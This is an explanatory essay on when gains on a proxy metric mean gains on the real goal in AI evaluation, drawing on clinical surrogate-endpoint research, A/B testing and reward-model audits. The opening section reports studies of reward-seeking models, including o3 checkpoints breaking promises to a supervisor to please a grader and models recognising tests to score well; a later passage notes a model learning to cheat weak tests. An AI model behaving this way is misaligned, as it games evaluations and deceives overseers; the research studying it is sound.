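None of these mechanisms requires the model to represent the process that scores it. A model that does represent it can adjust its behaviour to whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what they want.

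In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a model is reward-seeking by changing what it has learned about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking on that task. The grader's preference has to conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing.

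To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents that described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents that described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average during the run, while their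 choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, it increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The released o3 had further training, so the figures don't describe its behaviour.

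A reward-seeking model's responses in an audit depend on what it expects the auditor to reward. If the late version of o3 expected a reward for honesty, an audit would find few broken promises, but that low error would not carry over to tasks where the model expected a reward for completion. Asking the model about its motives may not help either. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which models recognised a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score well.

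Developers usually respond to a faulty stand-in by adding training tasks on which it and the intended objective favour different behaviour. This may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on the new tasks too.

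## When a gain on the stand-in means a gain on the goal

A developer who changes a prompt, a reward model or a training method can soon see whether there was a gain on the stand-in, S. They need other evidence to show a gain on the goal, V, because a model can raise its score just by learning what the grader scores highly. Clinical researchers face the same problem when a drug improves a test result and they want to know whether it helps patients.

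After a heart attack, frequent irregular heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs prevents sudden death. It compared the drugs with a placebo only in patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by a drug. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. A later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), lists 43 deaths from arrhythmia among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo. The cause of the extra deaths remained unknown.

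### Three claims about a stand-in

Irregular heartbeats went with deaths across patients, but the drugs' effect on heartbeats was no guide to their effect on deaths. People who call something a good stand-in may mean any of three things:

| Property | What it says | Evidence it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across responses | Responses with higher S tend to have higher V | S and V for one set of responses |
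| Prentice's criterion | Among responses with the same S, V is distributed alike with and without the change | S and V for responses from before and after one change |
| Trial-level surrogacy | The effect of a change on S predicts its effect on V | Effects on S and V for many changes |

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, wanted a comparison on the surrogate to be a valid test of whether a treatment affects the true outcome at all. His criterion therefore requires the true outcome to be independent of the treatment once we know the surrogate:

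P(V given S and T) = P(V given S)

Here T is 1 with the change and 0 without it. The stand-in S must also predict V. If both conditions hold, S accounts for the change's entire effect on V, and a change that has no effect on S has none on V. The criterion applies to one change at a time, so a stand-in that meets it for a new prompt may fail it for a new reward model.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose raters approve or reject 100 answers from an old model and 100 from a new one, and experts then check which answers are correct.

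| | Old model: answers | Old model: correct | New model: answers | New model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 40 (80%) | 70 | 42 (60%) |
| Rejected | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 48 |

Approval rises by 20 points, yet the new model gives 12 fewer correct answers, even though approved answers from both models are correct far more often than rejected ones. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome but still makes the outcome worse.

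Prentice's criterion fails in this example because answers with the same verdict are less likely to be correct when they come from the new model. If approved answers had stayed 80% correct and rejected ones 40%, the new model would have given 56 + 12 = 68 correct answers. The higher approval rate therefore adds 8 points, and the lower accuracy among both approved and rejected answers subtracts 20.

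*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways the paradox can arise. One is a direct effect on V that opposes the effect through S, as in the table. Another is confounding. For example, easy questions tend to get both high scores and correct answers, so S and V correlate even if raising the score on a given question doesn't make the answer more likely to be correct.

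The paradox can also arise when a change improves S for some cases and harms V for others. Suppose V equals S up to a score of 5 and stays at 5 for any higher score. A change raises S from 5 to 6 on nine answers and lowers it from 5 to 0 on a tenth. Average S rises by 0.4, but average V falls by 0.5. Prentice's criterion holds exactly here because S determines V, so meeting the criterion does not guarantee that a gain in average S means a gain in average V.

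### Evidence from many trials

Researchers can assess trial-level surrogacy without knowing how S and V are connected. They collect many randomised trials, estimate each treatment's effect on S and on V, and measure how well the effect on S predicts the effect on V. They usually report R², the squared correlation between the two effects, which is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if the effect on S doesn't help predict the effect on V.

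Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, discuss a surrogate used in breast cancer research: whether the surgeon finds no remaining invasive cancer after drug treatment. Patients with this response later have less than half the rate of relapse and similar events. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this response barely predicted its effect on those later events (R² = 0.03).

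The other surrogate was survival without relapse, in patients who had a particular type of tumour and took drugs after surgery. R² for overall survival was 0.85 after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. Using this surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial, because it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

Buyse and colleagues give another reason even a surrogate on the causal path can fail. Doctors see the surrogate and act on it, for example by treating patients more aggressively if some cancer remains. A drug that produces fewer complete responses may then do as well in the end as one that produces more. Similarly, if a company's staff rewrite low-scoring answers before users see them, a model with higher scores may bring users little benefit.

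### Combining several short-term measures

A single measure may miss much of what a change does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several, using two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures but not the long-term outcome. The other records the short-term measures and the outcome but not the treatment. The researcher uses the second dataset to predict the outcome:

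index(s, x) = average of V, given short-term measures s and background characteristics x

She then computes this index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If graduation rates rise by 0.5 percentage points for each mathematics point and by 1 for each reading point, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

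The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random, given the background characteristics. The short-term measures must jointly meet Prentice's criterion. The same measures and characteristics must also predict the same outcome in both datasets, a transport assumption that Athey and colleagues call comparability. We can't use the two datasets to test these assumptions jointly, since neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

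Adding measures can make it more plausible that Prentice's criterion holds. Clicks on an honest advertisement are correlated with purchases, but a misleading one can attract clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website reveals some of the difference between the two advertisements. A developer could likewise combine test results with a reviewer's rating and a record of whether the user had to ask for a correction.

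Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They built the index from three of the four sites, then used it to predict the long-term results at the fourth, Riverside, from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records. The predicted effect on employment was close to the actual effect, and its standard error was 35% lower. They propose a library of indices that researchers have checked in this way across several studies.

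Confounding is harder to fix by adding measures. An index can overestimate effects even when the treatment works entirely through the short-term measures (*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, 2024). For instance, people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so an estimate from these data would overstate how much an extra hour of use this week increases use next year.

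*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from online platforms and universities had learned about this problem. On the radio service Pandora, several methods based on non-experimental data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign. Most of the experts still thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and they found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the long-term metric. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

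The exceptions tend to involve content quality. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, they were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Preference training carries a similar risk, because an answer can please a rater at first and disappoint the user later.

### Deciding whether to ship a change

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. When a team changes a prompt or swaps a model, an automatic evaluation measures the effect on S. To measure the effect on V, such as how many customers get their problem solved, the team would normally run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Schultzberg asks when the team can skip that test.

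Two examples prove that meeting Prentice's criterion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain on S to predict a gain on V. In one, V depends only on S and unrelated noise, so the criterion holds for every change. Half the changes raise S by 1 point and half raise it by 2. In a change that raises S by 1, a point of S is worth either +1 or −1 on V, with equal chances. In a change that raises S by 2, each point is worth +½ or both are worth −½, again with equal chances. Every change therefore moves V up or down by exactly one point, and the gain on S doesn't help predict which.

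In the other example, each change raises S and V by the same amount, so the effect on S predicts the effect on V perfectly. But S and V each contain separate noise, so S measures the improvement imperfectly, and among cases with the same S, those with the change still have higher V on average. Prentice's criterion therefore fails, even though the team could safely use S to decide.

#### Removing noise from past results

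To learn how the two effects are related, the team needs a log of past changes with estimates of both. Noise in those estimates makes the relation look weaker, as with attenuation in a regression. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent with 200 past changes and these variances, in squared percentage points:

| | True effects | Noise | Measured effects | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
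| Effect on S | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Effect on V | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The true R² is 0.6, but the R² computed from the measured effects is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might wrongly discard a useful evaluation.

The correction subtracts the known noise variance from each measured variance, giving 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The covariance between the measured effects, 0.465, needs no correction if their errors are unrelated. The corrected R² is 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53.

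The correction fails if the errors are correlated, which can happen when a team computes S and V from the same user sessions. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the estimate averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.6. Sigerson and colleagues describe a way to see this problem by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. This removes any real effects, yet the estimated effects on two metrics are still correlated. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two parts and estimate the effect on S from one part and the effect on V from the other.

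A log can also be misleading if it contains only changes that passed an earlier check on S. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R² from such a log was 1, but the true value was 0.6.

#### The rule

Schultzberg assumes that the true effects and the errors follow normal distributions. In the running example, past changes raised S by 0.5 points and V by 0.05 points on average. For a new change with a measured gain of x points on S,

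predicted gain on V = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope, 0.093, is the covariance (0.465) divided by the variance of the measured effects on S (5). The true gain on V varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. If the measured effect on S is 2, the predicted gain on V is 0.19, with a 19% chance that the change does not raise V.

Suppose the team accepts up to a 10% risk that a change it ships doesn't raise V, or that a change it drops would have. It then ships a change without an A/B test if x is at least 2.94, drops it if x is −3.02 or lower, and tests everything in between. The team would ship about 14% of changes, drop 6% and test the remaining 80%, so even a fairly strong relation lets it skip only a fifth of the tests.

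These thresholds assume that the team knows the true averages and variances. When Schultzberg estimated them from 100 simulated changes and set the risk at 5%, the actual share of harmful or useless changes among those shipped exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulated logs. With 400 changes, it exceeded 5% in 6% of the logs. A hidden mixture of changes caused larger errors. When one change in five came from a group with a weaker link between S and V, 26% of shipped changes failed to help, although the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%.

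#### When the judge treats the versions differently

The evaluation often relies on an AI judge. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. In any pass-or-fail check, error rates that are the same for both versions being compared only shrink the measured gain, here from 2 percentage points to 1.7. Shrinking every effect by the same factor leaves R² unchanged.

Now suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. If 65% of the new replies are good, the judge misses another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points of them, and the true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

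People can label replies from both versions to measure the judge's accuracy on each. If the team knows only that each accuracy rate differs by at most 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

#### Mixing different kinds of change

Pooling different kinds of change gives you more data but can create a correlation between S and V that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both S and V, and model swaps tend to raise both, but within each group the changes in S and V are unrelated. The pooled data can give an R² of 0.81, even though you couldn't use S to pick the better of two prompt edits or two model swaps.

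Schultzberg simulated two groups, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with an R² of 0.02, which gave a pooled R² of 0.27. When a team applied the rule fitted to both groups together to the weaker group, with a 5% risk limit, 10.6% of the changes it shipped failed to help. With a rule fitted to the weaker group alone, the team would have run an A/B test on every change.

#### Headlines on Upworthy

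Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that ran randomised tests of different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100, and V was the share of readers who clicked. After exclusions, the data contained 183 headline changes.

True differences made up an estimated 93% of the variance in the effects on S and 74% in the effects on V, so noise was not the main obstacle. But the corrected R² was only 0.023. At a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points on the 100-point scale before shipping, which no change could reach, so all 183 changes went to an A/B test.

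AI judges may still be useful for headlines. A clear headline may satisfy readers' curiosity without a click, and a judge asked to predict clicks might do better. The 183 cases also mixed ten kinds of headline change, with too few of each to analyse separately. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used the same archive to study language models as substitutes for readers. The models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but calibrating them to human results closed the gap.

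#### What the team stops seeing

Once a team uses the rule, it no longer learns how the changes it ships or rejects without a test affect V. Schultzberg simulated a team whose evaluation went bad partway through, so that each point gained on S beyond 2 began to lower V. The team went on shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, and 31% of those failed to help. It still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but these revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

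When the team ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, the tests revealed the problem in 96% of cases, typically within three or four rounds of decisions. A lower audit rate requires fewer tests but takes longer to reveal a problem.

### Training changes as trials

In training, each change to the reward, the data or the algorithm counts as one trial, no matter how many responses the developer scores. A developer who scores a million responses from three changes can estimate each change's effect on S precisely, but has at most three pairs of effects, on S and on the goal, to compare.

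Sigerson and colleagues say that even large online platforms, which run more than 10,000 experiments a year, often have too few long-run experiments to learn a surrogate from experimental data alone. Training runs cost far more than most product experiments, so few AI developers are likely to have a long log of comparable runs with V measured for each. Estimates from a short log are very uncertain. With eight trials, the 95% interval for Buyse and colleagues' better surrogate ran from 0.67 to 1.

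The log may also contain less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones, because platforms tend to stop experiments that are going badly. A developer who abandons every training run in which S falls will have the same problem.

Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. A team can partly check this by testing whether S and V have the same relationship across different kinds of change. The team can also predict the effects of changes left out of the fit, then regress the measured effects on the predictions. The intercept should be close to 0 and the slope close to 1. A stricter test for training would leave out every run that used one method and check whether runs that used the other methods predict that method's results.

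Passing these checks is weak evidence about a method that raises S in a new way. Buyse and colleagues warn that a surrogate established with older drugs may fail for one with a new mechanism. How well a surrogate works also depends on which treatments are available later. In advanced colorectal cancer, R² between treatment effects on tumour progression and on survival was 0.98 in 10 trials from a time when patients had few further treatments, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials.

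Optimising S can break the relation between S and the goal. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people active on day 7 tend to remain active on day 60. If a team sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises without the loyalty that used to come with it.

Gains on the stand-in can stop meaning gains on the goal within a single training run. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, results on the full tests improved for about 100 steps before the model learned to cheat the weak ones. The policy had changed, although the algorithm and the reward had not. A developer who compared the two scores only over the first 100 steps would have concluded that gains on the weak tests were real.

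Trial-level evidence is therefore most useful for small, frequent changes, such as prompt edits, where a team can build a log and keep auditing it. A new training method has no past trials to learn from, so the developer needs gold labels on responses from the newly trained model.

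## Detecting the gap with a validation subsample

Gold labels on a new model's responses can show whether a gain is real, but developers can rarely afford many. They have to choose which responses to label so that a few labels reveal how large the error is and what it varies with.

### Drawing the sample

Validation usually starts with a random sample from the population of interest, such as all the answers a model gave to users last month. Every answer has the same chance of selection, so the sample's average error is an unbiased estimate of the population's.

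Survey economists prefer to check a random part of their main survey against records, rather than a group whose records happen to be available. The payroll study described earlier covered one company, so anyone who used its results to correct a national survey had to assume that other workers made similar errors. A random part of the national survey contains the same kinds of people answering the same questions. The relation it shows between reported and true earnings should hold for the whole survey, provided that few of those selected refuse access to their records.

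An AI developer's convenience sample might be a public benchmark or the answers that users complained about. Dobi and colleagues, who measure rule-breaking content at Pinterest, found that the share of views going to such content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. They also warn that a convenience sample gives the wrong error rates for an AI labeller if widely viewed content is harder to label than the rest. Pinterest's human reviewers therefore check a random subsample drawn the same way as the main sample.

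### How many labels

Suppose an expert checks 300 random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, 300 random answers would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

A rate below 1% can still do harm after training. The reward model in an earlier example gave 20 extra points to one response in 1,000, and a random sample of 300 responses would contain none of these 74% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one.

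Comparing groups takes more labels than estimating an overall average. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and the developer labels 400 answers. The 95% interval for the average error is then ±0.1 points. If half the answers are long, the interval for the difference in average error between long and short answers is ±0.2. If only a tenth are long, it is ±0.33, because the estimate for long answers uses only 40 labels.

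### Finding what the error varies with

A developer can detect differential error only by recording the features that might drive it. Likely candidates include length, stated confidence, agreement with the user, and which policy wrote the response. The developer then fits a regression to the validation subsample:

error = a + c × V + d × W + remainder

W is one of the recorded features, and the regression can include several. A negative c indicates mean-reverting error, and a nonzero d indicates differential error. Without V in the regression, the coefficient on W is λ, the bias in the earlier formula β = β* + λ.

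Random mistakes in the gold labels make c look more negative than it is, because a label that is too high raises V and lowers the error by the same amount.

The level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so the regression should compare responses to the same prompt. This requires at least two gold-labeled responses per prompt and a common scale for S and V.

### Oversampling rare cases

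A simple random sample contains few rare cases, so a developer may label those at a higher rate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses are long, and the developer labels 200 of those and 200 of the rest, chosen at random. The stand-in is wrong on 60 of the long responses and 10 of the others. That is 17.5% of the labelled responses, which overstates the overall error rate because long responses make up half of the sample but only 5% of all responses. Each labelled long response represents 2.5 responses (500 / 200), and each of the others represents 47.5 (9,500 / 200). The estimated number of errors is therefore 60 × 2.5 + 10 × 47.5 = 625, or 6.25% of all responses.

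Dobi and colleagues use this method every day. They make the chance of drawing an item proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from an existing safety model, and γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky items. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, so that errors on items with a risk score of zero can still be found. At the same labelling budget, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

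Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. But at γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection received very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by only 63%, and the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

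### Which responses to sample

All of this assumes a fixed population, but training creates a new one. A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers may correct it and then check the correction on the same test set. This check can miss reward bias substitution, in which removing the reward for one feature pushes the policy towards a related feature that the reward model also overrates (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026).

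In the basic version of such a repair, the developer regresses the score on several features across the audit distribution, then subtracts the fitted effect of one of them, such as length. If the same regression is run on the repaired score, the length coefficient is exactly zero. The repaired score therefore automatically passes a test for length bias on that distribution, whatever the repair does to the trained model.

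Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the repaired score. They look at how average V and the averages of other spurious features change. A feature is spurious if average V doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

| Average V | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
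|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the distribution of the audit data the developer used to fit the repair. In one simulation, changing only the average length in that data turned a contaminated success into harmful substitution.

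### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish among successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true V of every response in the audit.

Their proof uses responses with three features: length, confidence and quality. V is quality alone, S is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length. In the audit data the three features are unrelated. In the reference policy's responses, however, length may be correlated with the other two. Training on the original score then raises length and, with it, anything positively correlated with length. The repair removes this push, so it changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The same formula gives the change in average quality. With β = 1, four reference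 policies give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in V | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, both scores, and V are the same in all four rows, so every audit result is the same too. In the original proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. Any change in a spurious feature counts under the definitions, even a reduction in another bias. The table reverses the correlation so that confidence rises, and the argument still holds.

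The theorem applies when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's responses, as in most public benchmarks. If the two are the same and the developer knows β, they can estimate what training will produce by reweighting the audit responses by exp(S/β). The estimate is poor when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the audit contains few or none of them.

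The proof also doesn't show how often audit scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study that trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The other reward models judged the results of using each one for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, had a rank correlation with the quality of those results of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Audit accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

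A second theorem states that adding responses from both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, if the developer measures V and every spurious feature on them. The proof is short because the averages of these measurements define the outcomes.

The result covers only the features the developer tracks. If a test of length, confidence and sycophancy finds no substitution among those three, the policy may still have shifted towards something else, such as heavy formatting. Averages can also hide a change. If half the answers become more confident and half become less so, average confidence can stay the same.

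### A penalty on length

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, and ran each setting four times.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
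| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. But the model answered far fewer open questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

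Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The evidence that training pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Average confidence rose by only 4 percentage points, and Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy's rewards had come to depend more on confidence. They suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which reward models already score too low. The experiment also used only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52.

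### Retesting published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published fixes for length bias on five reward models. Instead of training a policy, they had each reward model choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, which takes less compute.

Huang and colleagues correct scores for length by fitting a curve relating score to length across all prompts and subtracting it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

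The two figures can differ because prompts differ. Suppose essay prompts get long answers and high scores, while arithmetic prompts get short answers and low scores. Length and score are then correlated across all answers, even if length doesn't affect the score for any one prompt. Subtracting the overall relation would make the reward model favour short answers to every prompt. After the repair, all four newer reward models did favour shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. On school mathematics problems, they favoured longer answers, more strongly than any length preference they had shown before.

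The effects on quality were mostly small. For two reward models, the responses chosen after the repair lost slightly more AlpacaEval comparisons against the original choices than they won, and for two others they won slightly more than they lost. The largest drop was in mathematics, where accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other repair, Fein and colleagues' method, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. It weakened the link between length and score within AlpacaEval prompts for all five reward models. The chosen responses won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four models, but only 46.2% for the fifth. Because the retest tracked no feature other than length, the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

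### Features that move together

One feature can substitute for another when the two are correlated, so a developer can look for correlations in advance. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that an AI judge marked as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although this measurement doesn't show that it would.

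The result depended on how the researchers measured sycophancy. They also had yes-or-no verdicts from the same models on a separate question. Those verdicts had no reliable relation to the length of the open-ended response and agreed with the judge's labels only 72% of the time. A developer should therefore measure a feature on the response under study, not on the model's answer to another question.

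Such measurements are rare. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five, V fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the retests above. Another 12 reported that V rose for the resulting policy but did not report what happened to a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in V on the policy's responses.

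Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair with at least two reference policies, using best-of-n selection or a short training run. The developer should report V along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Gold labels for each policy

A developer comparing many policies can reuse one set of gold labels if the relation between S and V is the same across policies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tests this condition with a small additional sample from each policy.

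They first collect gold labels for some of a base policy's responses and fit a function f that predicts V from an AI judge's score and, in the recommended version, the response's length. For a new policy, the judge scores fresh responses and f converts the scores into predictions of V. The developer then collects 50 to 200 gold labels on the new policy's responses and tests whether

average of (V − f) = 0

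If the average clearly differs from zero, the transport assumption has failed for that policy. The developer should then refit f using labels from the new policy, or make no claims about the policy's absolute quality.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model they told to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 1, were the gold labels.

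The first three new policies passed the test. The unhelpful policy failed, with an average of −0.31, so the predictions greatly overstated its quality. In a separate programming experiment, the test also showed that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

Smaller errors are harder to catch. Suppose the differences between V and f have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer uses Landesberg and Narayan's threshold, which limits the chance of any false alarm across four policies to about 5%. The chance of detecting an average error is then:

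| Gold labels per policy | Error of 0.02 | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 23% | 85% |
| 100 | 7% | 50% | 99% |
| 200 | 14% | 85% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 100 labels can rule out a large average error, but passing the test gives little evidence about whether one of two similar policies is 0.02 better. Even a large sample can miss errors that cancel, for example if f scores a policy's medical answers too high and its legal ones too low. Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the test for subgroups and for different ranges of the score, and repeating it over time because the relation can drift.

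The method is cheap if gold labels come from another AI model. Labelling all responses from the five policies with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Scoring them with the cheap judge and collecting gold labels for 5% of the base policy's responses cost $4.05. This ranked 99% of pairs of policies correctly, compared with an average of 94% across all sample sizes and shares of gold labels.

The $4.05 does not include the tests on new policies, which Landesberg and Narayan estimate add 10% to 20% to the cost at first. At their prices, 50 labels for each of the four new policies would add 11%, and 200 labels each would add 43%. Labels from human experts would cost far more. Because the labels came from GPT-5, the experiment could not detect errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge.

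### Detectors that need few or no gold labels

Developers can look for warning signs before paying for gold labels. One is that the new policy writes responses unlike those in the original sample. Landesberg and Narayan calculated what share of the base policy's responses would be typical of each new policy, based on the probabilities that the new policy gives them. They use this measure to decide whether old responses can stand in for new ones, with 70% as the minimum. As a detector of error in f, it would have done badly:

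| New policy | Share of base responses typical of it | Test with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | 80% | Passed |
| Different system prompt | 49% | Passed |
| Larger model | 19% | Passed |
| Unhelpful | 26% | Failed |

A developer who treated anything below 70% as a warning would have caught the unhelpful policy but raised two false alarms. No threshold would have separated the unhelpful policy from the other three, because the larger model's responses differed even more from the original responses.

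Another warning sign is that more than 5% of the judge's scores for a new policy fall outside the range in the calibration data, where no gold labels support f's estimates. This check needs no new gold labels, but it can't detect when a score within the range now corresponds to worse answers.

An AI judge can also replace gold labels in a search for biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, whose work Lamparth and colleagues describe, rewrote responses to add a particular attribute without changing their length, then compared how a reward model and a stronger AI judge scored the change. For the reward model in the length-penalty experiment, 10 of 17 candidate attributes raised the reward but lowered the judge's score. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The search did not cover stated confidence, and its results depend on the judge being right.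 A policy may not learn to exploit every bias the search finds.

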